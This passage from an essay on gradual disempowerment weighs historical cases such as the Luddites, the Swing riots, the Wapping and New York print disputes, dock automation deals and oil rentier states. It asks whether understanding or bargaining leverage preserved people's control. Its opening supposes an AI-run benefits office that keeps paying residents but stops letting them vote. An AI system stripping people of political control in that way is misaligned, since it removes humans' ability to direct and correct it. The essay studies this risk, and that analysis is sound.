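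Barnett's argument is also about how well people live, and he doesn't claim that they would keep control. In the cases here, rights have protected welfare more reliably than control, perhaps partly because protecting welfare is less of a burden on others. A rich country can keep a king in his palace for very little money, but if it let him choose the government, it would have to live with his choices. Timothy W. won a place at school but no say in how the district ran it. The convention on disability is a partial exception because it protects people's decisions, though these are mostly about their own lives and so place little burden on others. Patients in wartime Germany and Poland lost even their lives when the people in charge wanted the beds. An AI-run benefits office that could afford it might therefore keep paying the residents of version B for generations after it stopped letting them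 vote on the amount.

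## English weavers, cloth finishers and threshers who understood the machines, 1800 to 1840

Many English textile workers in the early nineteenth century had worked with looms, shears or knitting frames since childhood. They could explain what the new machines did and who profited from them, and they asked Parliament for specific laws. Most of them still lost, but some held out much longer than others, and the differences between them help to show why understanding was not enough to give them control.

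### What the workers told Parliament

In 1780 cotton spinners complained to a parliamentary committee about some spinning machines because "the Patent Machines are generally in the Hands of the Rich", who kept them in factories. They had little against the jenny, which was small enough to use at home and which poor people owned. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, use the complaint to show that who owned the machines mattered to workers from the start.

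Cotton weavers asked for a legal minimum wage in 1808, and the House of Commons refused. Four years later the framework knitters of the Midlands, who made stockings and lace, sent Parliament a bill. They objected to employers who paid them in goods instead of money, and to cheap stockings cut from wide cloth and sewn together, which they thought were ruining the trade's reputation. They had little reason to fear their knitting frame as new technology, since it was more than two centuries old. The Commons passed a weakened version of the bill, but the House of Lords rejected it.

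Because Parliament kept refusing to act on their wages, more weavers began to demand seats there and the right to vote. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to call for reform, and troops broke up the meeting in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

That same year David Ricardo, the leading economist of the time and a new member of Parliament, told the Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1821 he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably helped to persuade him, though nobody has found a particular moment when it did. If so, the weavers understood the effect of machinery before he did. His change of mind gained them little, because he still didn't want to discourage the use of machines.

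Petitions may overstate how much the ordinary weaver knew, since the best-informed workers usually wrote them. Weavers who wanted help also had a reason to exaggerate their poverty. But witnesses with no sympathy for them described the same decline. In 1835 a Commons committee on the handloom weavers calculated that a week's earnings bought about 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds by the early 1820s, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. John Fielden, a large cotton manufacturer, argued for regulated wages on the weavers' behalf, but the Commons voted the proposal down. A royal commission reported in 1841 that the best thing weavers could do was leave the trade and keep their children out of it.

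### How the weavers lost their bargaining power

Handloom weaving had boomed after 1780, when factories began to produce cheap yarn faster than the existing weavers could use it. The table combines estimates of employment and machinery from Allen's *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2017) with average weekly earnings from Acemoglu and Johnson. A shilling (s) was worth 12 pence (d).

| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Cloth woven by power | Weaver's weekly earnings |
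|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | Hundreds | 0% | 20s |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% | 8s 3d |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55% | 6s 3d (in 1830) |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% | – |

Weavers' earnings fell by almost 60% between 1806 and 1820, although hand weavers still made nine-tenths of the cloth in 1820. There were too few power looms before 1820 to explain most of the fall, though Acemoglu and Johnson connect the two. Allen uses a different series, in which weavers stayed prosperous until about 1817. That would bring the fall closer to the spread of power looms, but these looms were still a small part of the industry then.

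Competition from other people better explains the early fall. A loom was cheap, people could learn to use it quickly, and the whole family could help at home. High pay therefore attracted thousands of newcomers, including spinners who had lost their work to machines, and the number of weavers kept rising while their earnings fell. Merchants needed weavers, but any weaver who refused a low rate knew that another nearby would accept it.

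Until about 1820 the industry depended on the weavers as a group, and they might have had considerable leverage if they could have stopped work together. Machines then took away even that potential leverage. By the mid-1820s a boy minding two power looms could weave up to fifteen times as much as a weaver in a cottage. Near Colne in Lancashire, a weaving family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 but only 12 in 1833.

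Many handloom weavers stayed in the trade even when factories paid better. In 1820 the average cotton factory worker earned about a quarter more than they did. Factories had few jobs for them, employing only about 11,000 weavers that year. But the historian E. P. Thompson also stressed how much people disliked giving up control over their day. At home a weaver decided when to start, when to eat with the family and how hard to work, while a factory owner decided these things for his workers. Some weavers evidently accepted a lower standard of living to keep that control, until they could no longer afford to.

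Allen argues that the weavers' prosperity helped bring in the power loom. William Horrocks patented one in 1802 whose shuttle crossed the cloth about 35 times a minute, averaged over the day, while a good hand weaver managed 65. The slower machine could still compete because hand weavers had become so expensive, and because factory owners could run it for longer hours and hire women to work it for less.

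To test this, Allen estimated the cost of weaving a standard piece of cotton cloth by each method. Hand-woven cloth sold for about 300 pence a piece between 1800 and 1817. With a second machine to prepare the yarn, a power loom needed an average speed of 33 to match that price, close to what Horrocks's loom achieved. Allen estimated that if weavers had still earned 70% of a building labourer's wage, as they had around 1770, the cloth would have sold for 245 pence. The power loom would then have needed a speed of about 70, which engineers did not reach until around 1820. Someone would have had to fund the extra years of development without income from the machine.

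These are estimates from a model, but Ireland offers some support for them. Ulster's linen manufacturers could have used the same power looms with small changes, yet in the 1840s they still relied on hand weavers, whose wages were very low. After famine and emigration reduced the number of workers and raised wages in the 1850s, the manufacturers began to switch to power looms.

Allen's argument complicates the leverage view because the more a scarce group can charge, the more its customers gain by finding a substitute. A group with strong bargaining power can therefore lose it sooner. The argument also suggests that a minimum wage for hand weaving, the weavers' favourite remedy, might have failed, since it would have made power looms more profitable unless Parliament had restricted them as well. A defender of the comprehension view could therefore say that the weavers understood what was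 happening to them but not what would change it. But they had no obviously better plan, and any law to restrict the looms would have had to pass the same Parliament that had refused them a minimum wage.

### The croppers and the Luddites

Croppers, who finished woollen cloth, were in a stronger position. They brushed up the surface with teasels and cut it level with heavy hand shears. A careless cropper could spoil a piece that other people had spent weeks making. Yorkshire had only a few thousand croppers, the skill took years to learn, and they kept up a strong union even though the law forbade it. In 1802 croppers at Benjamin Gott's mill in Leeds, one of the largest in the woollen industry, went on strike because he had hired two apprentices they considered too old, and he gave way.

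Two machines could do much of the croppers' work. The gig mill, which raised the surface of the cloth, dated from the sixteenth century, and inventors had patented a shearing frame in the 1780s. Yorkshire manufacturers still used very few of either in 1806. The croppers probably understood these machines no better than the weavers understood looms. But an employer who offended his croppers could not simply hire a neighbouring family to replace them.

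They also had legal protection, because a statute of 1552 banned gig mills. The law alone can't explain the delay, since manufacturers in Gloucestershire had used gig mills for years despite it. Yorkshire's croppers were organised enough to make employers take the ban seriously. Parliament suspended the old rules in 1803 and repealed them in 1809, so the croppers lost this protection once manufacturers wanted it removed.

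In 1811 framework knitters in Nottinghamshire began breaking knitting frames at night and signing threatening letters with the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. They tended to break the frames of employers who underpaid or made cheap cut stockings, and to leave others alone. Early in 1812 some employers agreed to pay more.

Croppers in Yorkshire took up the same methods that year against shearing frames. The government stationed about 12,000 soldiers in the troubled counties, more than Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808, as the historian Eric Hobsbawm noted. In March Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. In April well over a hundred men attacked Rawfolds Mill near Huddersfield, where the owner had barricaded himself in with a few soldiers and workers. The defenders drove them off and fatally wounded two. Later that month Luddites shot dead another mill owner, William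 Horsfall. A special court sat at York in January 1813, and the authorities hanged 17 men for Horsfall's murder, the attack on the mill, and raids for weapons and money.

The machines then spread quickly. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* cites figures from the time for Yorkshire. Between 1806 and 1817, the number of gig mills there rose from 5 to 72, and the number of mechanical shears rose from about 100 to 1,462. Of 3,378 croppers, 1,170 had no work and another 1,445 had only part-time work.

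The croppers surely understood their trade as well in 1817 as they had in 1806, but they had lost both their legal protection and their ability to frighten employers. They lost the two within a few years of each other, so it is hard to tell which loss did more harm. Printers and dockers who faced new machines in the twentieth century had legal unions, which makes them a clearer comparison.

### War, population and the ban on unions

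The weavers had other disadvantages besides machines and newcomers. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832. War with France and trade disputes with the United States disrupted exports and made food expensive, and when peace came in 1815, many soldiers came home looking for work. The population was also growing faster than ever before. Any of these could have pushed wages down.

But workers in cotton factories faced most of the same conditions. Acemoglu and Johnson find that real factory wages fell by about 10% between 1806 and 1820, while handloom weavers' real earnings fell by more than half. Some of the difference came from the end of a boom, because weavers had earned about twice as much as factory workers in 1806. But weavers ended up earning less than factory workers, so they lost more than the extra pay from the boom.

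The ban on unions is harder to set aside. Parliament outlawed combinations of workers in 1799 and 1800 and did not lift the ban until 1824. Employers agreed among themselves not to hire workers who had left a rival, and the government never prosecuted them. Weavers did strike, notably in 1808 and 1818, but it was difficult to organise workers in thousands of scattered cottages in secret. By the time they could form unions openly, manufacturers were installing power looms faster than ever, and strikes by hand weavers had begun to lose their force. If unions had been legal in 1806, weavers might have kept more of their earnings for a decade or so. The gain would have come from bargaining power, since they already understood their position.

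Understanding was therefore not enough to protect these workers. We can't conclude that it was irrelevant, because weavers, framework knitters and croppers all knew their trades well, and there was no similar group of ignorant workers to compare them with. Ignorance might have made things worse. The framework knitters, for example, could single out the worst employers only because they knew what each one paid. People who hold the joint view would also have expected the weavers to lose, so the defeat is evidence only against the idea that people can keep control through understanding alone.

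### Breaking threshing machines

Farm labourers in southern England had neither the croppers' rare skill nor their union. Many spent the winter threshing, or beating grain out of its husks by hand, which could provide up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine let each worker do about five times as much. From August 1830 labourers burned barns and haystacks, attacked officials and smashed machines, often after sending farmers letters in the name of an imaginary Captain Swing. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, count more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830.

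Historians had also blamed a bad harvest, harsh poor relief and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. To find out how much the machines mattered, Caprettini and Voth searched newspapers and farm surveys for threshing machines in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26% of the parishes where they found a machine and in 14% of the rest. The gap might have had other causes, and farmers who expected trouble might have avoided buying a machine, so they also compared parishes by soil. Heavy clay was less suitable for wheat, the only grain that farmers could profitably thresh by machine. Parishes with heavy soil had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830, but they had not been noticeably calmer before.

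By this method, one extra machine led to more than six extra riots, compared with about 0.4 in the simple comparison. There is much better evidence that machines caused riots than for how many they caused. The larger figure is hard to take literally, because the average parish had only 0.3 riots, and it may include effects of soil on unrest that had nothing to do with threshing. The smaller figure is too low, because most machines never appeared in the newspapers.

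Caprettini and Voth also found that the link between machines and riots was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns. Labourers there had little bargaining power because they had fewer alternatives, but they also had less to lose by rioting than labourers near a town, who could look for other work.

The rioters had some leverage because they could burn a farmer's barn even if he no longer needed them to thresh. Arson also took less organisation than a strike, since one man could do it at night and was hard to catch. But the army put down the riots, and the courts passed 252 death sentences. The authorities carried out 19 of these and shipped hundreds of other labourers to Australia. In the Nash split, the threat of arson lowers the farmer's fallback, but the labourer's falls too because he could be hanged.

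The riots may still have delayed the machines. Hobsbawm and George Rudé, who wrote a 1969 history of the riots, thought that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. A 2017 version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that technology adoption and patenting both slowed for decades in the areas with riots. This result is weaker evidence than the findings on what caused the riots, because it isn't in the main text of the 2020 article.

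If the delay was real, these labourers slowed their replacement for longer than the better-organised croppers did. That doesn't prove that people can rely on disruption when nobody needs their work at all. Farmers still needed the labourers for the harvest, so they had to live among the people they had replaced for the rest of the year. Barns and haystacks were scattered across open country, where no army could guard them all. A government with few exposed targets, or with machines to watch them, would be less vulnerable to disruption.

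### Who gained from the riots

The riots also affected people far from the farms. The Whigs, a party led by aristocrats who favoured limited reform, formed a government in November 1830 and proposed to give more people the vote. Their bill passed a Commons vote in March 1831 by 302 to 301. They then called an election, which became almost a referendum on reform, and won a solid majority.

Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, tested whether the riots had helped reformers win seats. They counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies and compared the 1831 election results with those of 1830. Reformers gained more seats where there had been more riots nearby. In the most cautious estimate, the riots account for about half of the reformers' gains between the two elections.

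Aidt and Franck tested whether the places that rioted were already turning towards reform. The riots had spread along the roads from Sevenoaks in Kent, so they used each constituency's travel time from there to help predict how many riots it would have. This method gave even larger effects, enough to explain all of the reformers' gains. Riots also did not predict the 1830 election result, as one would expect if they changed voters' minds after that election. But the reformers' gains alone did not make reform law. The House of Lords rejected the bill in 1831 and gave way the next year only after unrest in the towns and a threat from the king to create new lords.

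Aidt and Franck think the episode supports the theory that ruling groups share power when they fear revolution. A vote is harder to take back than a promise of higher wages, which is easy to break once the rioters have gone home. In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues report the same pattern in other European countries and in Africa.

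However, the farm labourers who caused the fear did not get the vote. The Reform Act of 1832 raised the electorate from about 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, mostly by adding townspeople and tenants with enough property to qualify, which farm labourers did not have. The Whigs wanted the support of respectable property owners and did not want to answer to the people whose riots they had just put down. The labourers had enough disruptive power to change how others voted, but no control over what those voters did with the result. In 1834 the reformed Parliament passed a new Poor Law meant to deny able-bodied people help unless they entered a workhouse. Most farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884.

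## Printers and dockers who faced automation with different bargaining power

Newspaper printers in New York and London knew their trade as well as the croppers had known theirs, but they also had legal unions, high pay and the power to stop a newspaper overnight. In the 1970s and 1980s, both groups faced computers that could set type without them. The New York printers accepted the computers in return for jobs for life. The London printers went on strike against a publisher that had built a plant to run without them, and the publisher dismissed all the strikers.

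### How New York printers sold their veto

Compositors turned reporters' copy into type. For most of the twentieth century they used the Linotype, a machine that cast each line from molten metal. After the Second World War, newspapers could buy two kinds of equipment that needed fewer compositors. One ran a Linotype from punched tape, so a paper that bought tape from a news agency didn't need anyone to retype the story. The other replaced metal type with photographic film, and computers later made it far more productive.

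*Adapt or Resist?* (Parker, 2022) describes how the New York compositors' union, known as Big Six, held off automation. In the early 1950s, newspapers elsewhere in the country used about 3,000 tape units, while New York's dailies used none. The union later accepted tape, but on terms that made it too expensive for most papers. From 1961, a paper that wanted the machines had to train twice as many operators as it needed, on a 70-week course at full pay.

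In December 1962 the union struck four papers, and other publishers locked out their staff in response. The city went 114 days without its main newspapers. Vanity Fair's *The Long Goodbye* (2012) says the strike helped put four of them out of business. In 1965 publishers promised not to introduce automated equipment without the union's consent, and agreed to pay all direct savings from using outside tape into a union fund.

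The printers defended this veto by holding union meetings during working hours. At the New York Times in 1970, the meetings took up 17 hours of each day. The veto could also destroy the jobs it was meant to protect. The Long Island Star-Journal said it would go out of business unless it could automate. The union refused and struck the paper in 1968, and the paper closed for good.

By spring 1974 the Daily News had installed photographic typesetting machines and found people outside the union to run them. After the printers had slowed their work for 19 days, the News began setting the paper with the new machines and outside workers. Bertram Powers, president of the printers' union, Big Six, crumpled one of the new plates, and police arrested him. His members walked out, but the other newspaper unions crossed their picket line and the News kept publishing. Big Six settled after 16 days.

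The new contract gave the News and the Times an unlimited right to automate for eleven years. History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation* reports that 1,785 regular employees and full-time substitutes received guaranteed jobs in return. The guarantee lasted for life, even if the union never signed another contract. Printers also got a six-month paid leave, better pensions, and a bonus if they chose to retire. Time's *The Press* reported that they approved the deal by 1,009 votes to 41. In 1961 and 1963 they had narrowly accepted contracts that allowed much less automation but did not guarantee everyone's job.

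Oddly, the Daily News promised its printers so much just after showing that it could publish without them. Helen Zalph, a printer there, called the contract "kind of a miracle" in a 1981 interview in History Matters' *They Have Largely Destroyed The Pride Of Craft*. The paper may have been generous partly because Big Six was also bargaining with the Times, which kept using its 160 Linotypes until July 1978. The promise also covered a fixed group of ageing workers, so it would become cheaper every year as they retired. The publishers probably thought this was a reasonable price for ending the slowdowns and never having to ask permission again.

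### Wapping

London's print unions had even more control over their work. They decided how many people worked each shift and who filled each vacancy. They had also won a year-long dispute at The Times in 1979, when the owners tried to let journalists type their stories straight into the system. Blissett's *Fatally Divided?* describes how SOGAT, the larger of the two main print unions, tried to trade some of this control for job security. Its members would have been more flexible about who did which task, but the production workers at the national newspapers refused.

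Rupert Murdoch's News International owned The Sun, The Times, the News of the World and The Sunday Times. In 1985 it was fitting out a plant at Wapping in east London, supposedly to print a new evening paper. It was also secretly negotiating for the electricians' union to supply a different workforce. In early September someone smuggled out a trial copy of The Sun that this workforce had printed.

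Murdoch was not yet ready to produce all his papers at Wapping, and he was short of money after buying the film company Twentieth Century Fox. Blissett's interviewees, including managers, thought that a strike at that point would have won the unions a place in the new plant, though many jobs would still have gone. But members of a key SOGAT branch voted 520 to 306 against even a 24-hour strike. Blissett is a former union official, and people who have lost a dispute may like to believe they could have won it, but the managers had less reason to say so.

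News International then demanded an end to strikes and to union control over hiring. It also wanted managers to be free to set staffing levels and introduce any technology. In January 1986 Murdoch told the unions that at least 4,000 people would lose their jobs. SOGAT members had voted to strike by 3,534 to 52, and the walkout began on 24 January. The company dismissed all 5,500 strikers the next day. It had hired the road haulier TNT to deliver the papers, so railway workers could not block delivery. According to *The Wapping Dispute*, a page by Britain's trade union federation, the TUC, 670 printers at Wapping did work that had employed 6,800 people.

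The strikers picketed the plant for a year and twice voted down offers of compensation. In February 1987 the unions called off the strike without asking them. Murdoch's earlier offer still applied, but nobody got their old job back and the company no longer recognised either union.

News International had raised its fallback in the Nash split before the strike by securing a plant, people to run it and a way to deliver the papers. If any one of these had been missing, the printers could have cost the company most of its British revenue within days.

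### Law, unity and government

The two disputes also took place under different laws. Britain had recently made it unlawful for one group of workers to strike in support of another. SOGAT asked its members at newspaper wholesalers to refuse Murdoch's papers, and in Liverpool and Glasgow they largely did. A court then fined the union £25,000 and seized its assets, and in May the union dropped the boycott to get them back. News International managers told Blissett that a nationwide boycott would have forced them to settle. The law therefore helps explain why the printers couldn't find new leverage after losing what they had, but not how the company could print without them in the first place. American law wasn't generous to strikers either, since employers could permanently replace workers who struck over pay.

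The British government also sided with Murdoch. He spoke to the prime minister in the first weeks of the strike, and the police then closed roads and charged pickets to get his lorries out. New York's printers never faced anything similar, though they had little official sympathy. President Kennedy publicly criticised them in 1963, and a court temporarily banned their slowdowns in the winter before the settlement.

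Disunity is a weaker explanation for the print unions' defeat. SOGAT's leader and the London officials loathed each other, and by the end she and the leader of the other print union were barely speaking. Blissett thinks the unions lost the dispute because of these feuds. But the New York printers won lifetime jobs even though every other union at the Daily News was crossing their picket line.

The employers' aims differed too. New York's publishers wanted the machines, while Murdoch also wanted to end the unions' control. Yet in Australia his company introduced similar technology by agreement, kept recognising the printers' union and paid large sums to workers who volunteered to leave. The two disputes differ in too many ways to show how much each factor contributed, but they fit the leverage view's prediction that workers who know their trade equally well can end up with very different terms.

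### The dockers' bargain of 1960

Dockers on the American West Coast sold their leverage much earlier than either group of printers. Before containers, they loaded ships by hand, one crate or sack at a time. Their union, the ILWU, had rules about how heavy a load could be and how many men each gang had to have. Under one rule, dockers could restack cargo that truck drivers had put on pallets. Union leaders came to see these rules as something like property that employers could buy.

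In October 1960 the dockers gave up control over working methods in return for money and job security. ILWU Local 19's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement (M&M)* (1960) allowed employers to change working methods, use labour-saving devices and set gang sizes, as long as they respected the safety rules. Employers agreed to pay about $29 million into a fund by mid-1966. Part of it paid for retirement, including a lump sum of $7,920 for men who left at 65 after 25 years. Another part guaranteed a minimum weekly income if machines reduced the work available. Employers could not lay off fully registered dockers because of the changes.

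Over the same years the industry saved about $200 million, according to *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, an article on the local history site FoundSF. The fund was worth about a seventh of those savings, although dockers also received higher wages and better pensions. The union may have settled for too little. In 1960 few people foresaw how thoroughly containers would change shipping.

New York's dockers belonged to a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), and made a similar deal in 1964. After a strike, they accepted smaller gangs, and employers guaranteed 1,600 hours' pay a year to every docker who regularly reported for work. *A Useful and Remunerative Job* (Freeman, 2000) reports that containers still carried only 3% of the port's general cargo in 1966. The number of dockers fell from more than 35,000 in 1954 to 21,600 in 1970 and about 8,000 in 1989. Part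 of the early fall came from a new licensing system that removed casual workers. By 1989 each remaining docker moved six to seven times as much cargo as a docker had in 1954.

### What an employer is buying

In these deals, a union gave up some of its power to obstruct in exchange for a contract that would still hold after that power had gone. The worker from the Nash example could gain from such a trade. She gets 40 a year while the firm needs her, and 20 once a machine fully replaces her. If the machine arrives in three years, she will get 3 × 40 + 7 × 20 = 260 over ten years. A ten-year contract at 32 would give her 320, so she should accept less in the first three years to get more in the next seven.

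The worker's gain of 60 comes out of the firm's profits, so the firm will sign only if it can't bring in the machine without her consent, or if it expects a fight to cost more than 60. Once the machine is running, she has nothing left to bargain with. New York's dockers made their deal before most of the containers arrived. New York's printers' union, Big Six, nearly waited too long to make one, and the London printers did.

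Some workers had little bargaining power by the time they needed it. In 1945 a strike by New York's lift operators brought the city to a standstill. Building owners then installed lifts that passengers could operate themselves, and more than half the operators' jobs had gone by 1970. Their union won some severance pay, pensions and retraining but could not slow the change.

### The dock strike of October 2024

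On 1 October 2024, about 45,000 ILA members walked out at ports from Maine to Texas, their first coastwide strike since 1977. They wanted higher pay and a complete ban on automation. They went back to work three days later, after employers offered to raise wages by about 62% over six years. The two sides left automation for later talks.

The dockers' union and the port employers reached an agreement in January 2025, and nearly 99% of the union members who voted approved it the next month. It runs until September 2030 and keeps an existing ban on fully automated equipment. The union had asked for a complete ban on automation, but the agreement lets ports bring in semi-automated machines, such as cranes that do part of their work without a driver, if they also hire workers.

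The government helped the dockers this time. President Biden refused to use his legal power to order them back to work, and five weeks before an election his officials pressed employers to raise their offer. In December Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly supported the union's position on automation. Employers also could not have quickly gained Murdoch's advantage, however much they prepared. Automated terminals already existed in Rotterdam and Los Angeles, but nobody could secretly build replacements for the whole East Coast or send that much cargo elsewhere for long.

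The dockers still had this leverage sixty years after the first container deals because containers had replaced most of them but not all. Each crane driver now handled so much cargo that a few days without drivers was very expensive. Computerised typesetting, by contrast, left newspapers with almost no need for a compositor's skills, so the few printers who remained had little power.

Unlike the 1960 agreement, the 2025 contract preserves the dockers' power to obstruct, but it expires in 2030, when they will have to bargain again from whatever position they are in by then. In Rotterdam, dockers who struck in 2016 received job guarantees that lasted only until 2020. On the West Coast, the employers' right to modernise outlasted the 1960 fund. In a letter about an automated terminal in Los Angeles, the Pacific Maritime Association (2019), which represents employers, cited the 1960 agreement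 along with later contracts that allowed automation.

### Who the guarantees protected

The bargains mostly protected people who already belonged to the union. The 1960 agreement gave no such job guarantee to casual or partially registered dockers. In New York, almost no young printers could enter the trade after 1974. The Daily News had halved its number of printers by 1981, and the national printers' union dissolved in 1986. Freeman calls the security that these printers and dockers won a "magnificent accomplishment", but notes that the unions generally could not save jobs for the next generation.

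Even for the workers it covered, a guarantee protected income better than it protected control. Zalph recalled that in the old print shop, printers chased away any outsider who touched metal type. After the change to computers, the rules still reserved corrections for printers, but a reporter could correct a story without any printer noticing.

The Chicago Sun-Times had promised 96 printers virtual lifetime jobs. According to *Chicago Sun-Times Printers Win Age Bias Ruling*, an account by CWA, the union that absorbed the printers, the paper later tried to make the work so unpleasant that they would leave, and the printers won a ruling against it. Detroit newspapers offered $70,000 each to about 90 people with lifetime guarantees, who were free to refuse. Both cases support the entitlement view, because the promises still had value long after newspapers had stopped needing compositors. But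 outside institutions enforced the promises, which covered a small group that would eventually retire.

### Knowing when to settle

All these workers understood their trades, but they differed in how well they understood their employers, especially how soon those employers could manage without them. West Coast union leaders studied likely changes in shipping before deciding in 1957 to sell their work rules. According to FoundSF, they had realised they could not resist new technology indefinitely.

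In September 1973 Powers went to a printing trade show disguised as an apprentice, and a salesman told him that a new typesetting machine could make unionised printers irrelevant. He evidently still underestimated the threat, because he began another slowdown the next spring and only then discovered that the Daily News could print two million copies a day without his members. He still had time to get a contract.

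In London the information existed, but many of the people who needed it didn't believe it. Workers fitting out the Wapping plant had told members of a SOGAT maintenance branch that News International was preparing to print all its papers there. The branch called a meeting in June 1985 to share the evidence. No officers from the production departments came, partly because they looked down on maintenance workers and partly because of a quarrel over a union election. Some members later admitted they had refused to believe the evidence because of who supplied it. The company repeatedly denied the plan. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, the better-informed side had good reason to keep quiet when its interests diverged from the other side's.

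Disbelief alone doesn't explain the September vote. Some printers were afraid to strike because they already suspected that the company could publish without them, and others doubted that their national union would support them. Still, the next four months come close to separating the effect of leverage from the effect of understanding. In September many printers misjudged their position while they could still have done the company serious harm. By January hardly anyone doubted what Murdoch intended, but he no longer needed them to print his papers. Better understanding could have helped them in September, when they still had bargaining power.

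## Do states give a voice to the people they need?

Newspapers stopped bargaining with printers once they could publish without them. If governments behave the same way, people who stop being useful to the state should eventually lose their say in it, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Oil booms, conscription and medieval plagues all changed how much rulers needed ordinary people, so their history gives some idea of whether that fear is justified.

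### How oil money can free a government from its people

A rentier state gets its income from resources such as oil, so it depends little on taxing its people. Historians have argued that kings in early modern England and France had to consult taxpayers to raise more money, and that taxpayers demanded representation in return. A ruler who sells oil can avoid this bargain. He can also use the money to hand out jobs and subsidies, keep independent groups from forming, and pay for a larger police force and army. Oil production also employs few people, so few have the power to stop it.

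Until 2001, most of the evidence for this came from case studies of the Middle East. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Ross scored each government from 0 to 10 for democracy and tested whether fuel exports, as a share of the economy, predicted the score five years later. He allowed for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and the country's earlier score. An increase of one standard deviation in oil exports lowered the score by 0.49 points. A country with fuel exports worth about 45% of its economy, like Kuwait or Nigeria in the 1990s, would lose about 1.5 points.

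Poor countries lost more. Ross calculated what would happen if a country of 20 million people found a field producing $10 billion of oil a year. It would lose 0.93 points if its average income was $800 a year, but only 0.16 if its average income was $8,000.

Ross also found that exports of metals and other minerals had a similar effect to oil, while exports of food and other crops did not. This supports the leverage view. Mines and oil wells employ few people and governments collect much of the income, while farming employs many people and most of the proceeds go to private sellers.

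The evidence that taxation makes the difference is weaker. Governments that raised more of their revenue from personal and company taxes were more democratic, and accounting for these taxes shrank the estimated effect of oil by 17%. But the link between taxes and democracy faded within two or three years. John Waterbury, a political scientist who studied the Middle East, found that heavy taxes there had provoked revolts but not demands for democracy. Government spending and military spending each explained even less of the oil effect.

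The kind of work people do may matter too. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people in industry and services gain specialised skills, which strengthen their bargaining power against elites. A country can get rich from oil without many of its people doing such work.

### Two centuries of oil, or thirty years

Oil countries may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with oil. Some may have been autocratic long before anyone drilled a well. To account for this, Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared countries with themselves over time, using records going back as far as 1800. Of the 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only eight tended to become less democratic as resource income rose, while 19 tended to become more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern. They concluded that resources do not generally hold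 back democracy. Ross had seen a hint of this in 2001, when he reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant if he compared countries only with themselves.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied using the same data. They pointed out that a country that became slightly more democratic while it earned oil money might have become much more democratic without it. The only way to tell is to compare it with countries that had no oil.

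They also thought that most of the two centuries were uninformative. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person in a year before 1918, and until the late 1960s a handful of international companies took most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then took over the industry, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% in 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democratic more than twice as often as oil producers, and five times as often as countries that produced at least $500 of oil per person.

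This timing supports the leverage view. Several countries had produced oil for decades without any visible effect on democracy, and the effect appeared only after their governments began to collect the money. But Andersen and Ross say they can't prove that the takeovers were the cause, and the size of the effect depends on which year they treat as the turning point. Over five years, a typical difference in oil income lowered a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 if the turning point was 1980, and by 4.7 points if it was 1984. Even among oil producers after 1984, oil accounted for only about 3% of the changes in democracy within countries.

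After the takeovers, many rulers used their new national oil companies to hide how they spent the money, so citizens lost sight of the budget at about the same time as the government stopped needing their taxes. Oil income also made it easier to pay for repression. The oil evidence therefore can't completely separate the effects of people losing bargaining power from the effects of people losing understanding, or of rulers simply becoming stronger.

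In his 2013 review of the research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross thought there was robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. But Treisman argued in *Oil and Democracy in Russia* that where an oil industry is already well established, even big increases in oil income have only a minor effect on how a country is governed. And according to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, Thad Dunning found that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it. He argues that rich people in very unequal countries resist democracy because they expect poor voters to tax them, and that they resist less when oil already pays for the state. If he is right, income that doesn't depend on anyone's work can also make the rich less opposed to letting others vote.

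### Norway and Venezuela

Norway has consistently had the highest possible democracy score, even though its fuel exports were worth 13% of its economy in 1995. On Ross's average estimate, that much oil should have lowered the score by about half a point, before counting the benefit of higher income.

Norway had a government answerable to parliament from 1884, votes for all men from 1898 and votes for all women from 1913. Oil companies found Norway's first big field in 1969. By then the country had parties, courts and newspapers that could argue over the money, and a parliament that could decide how much to save. Andersen and Ross note that other studies have found the same general pattern, in which oil helps dictatorships survive but has no average effect on democracies.

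This is encouraging for the entitlement view, but Norway never stopped needing its people. The government still taxes wages and spending heavily, and most Norwegian workers do something other than produce oil. So Norway shows that a strong democracy can survive a large extra income, but not what would happen if that income replaced everyone's work.

Venezuela is a reason not to rely too much on the average. It held competitive elections for forty years after 1958 while depending largely on oil revenue. Hugo Chávez, elected in 1998, then used high oil revenues to pay for popular programmes while weakening the courts and the independent press. But the worst repression came under his successor, after oil prices collapsed in 2014. A simple theory that more oil money means less democracy would not have predicted that.

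### Soldiers and voters

The idea that people who fight for a state deserve a say in it is at least 2,400 years old. An anonymous Athenian writer who opposed democracy admitted that it was fair for the poor to have power in Athens because they rowed its warships.

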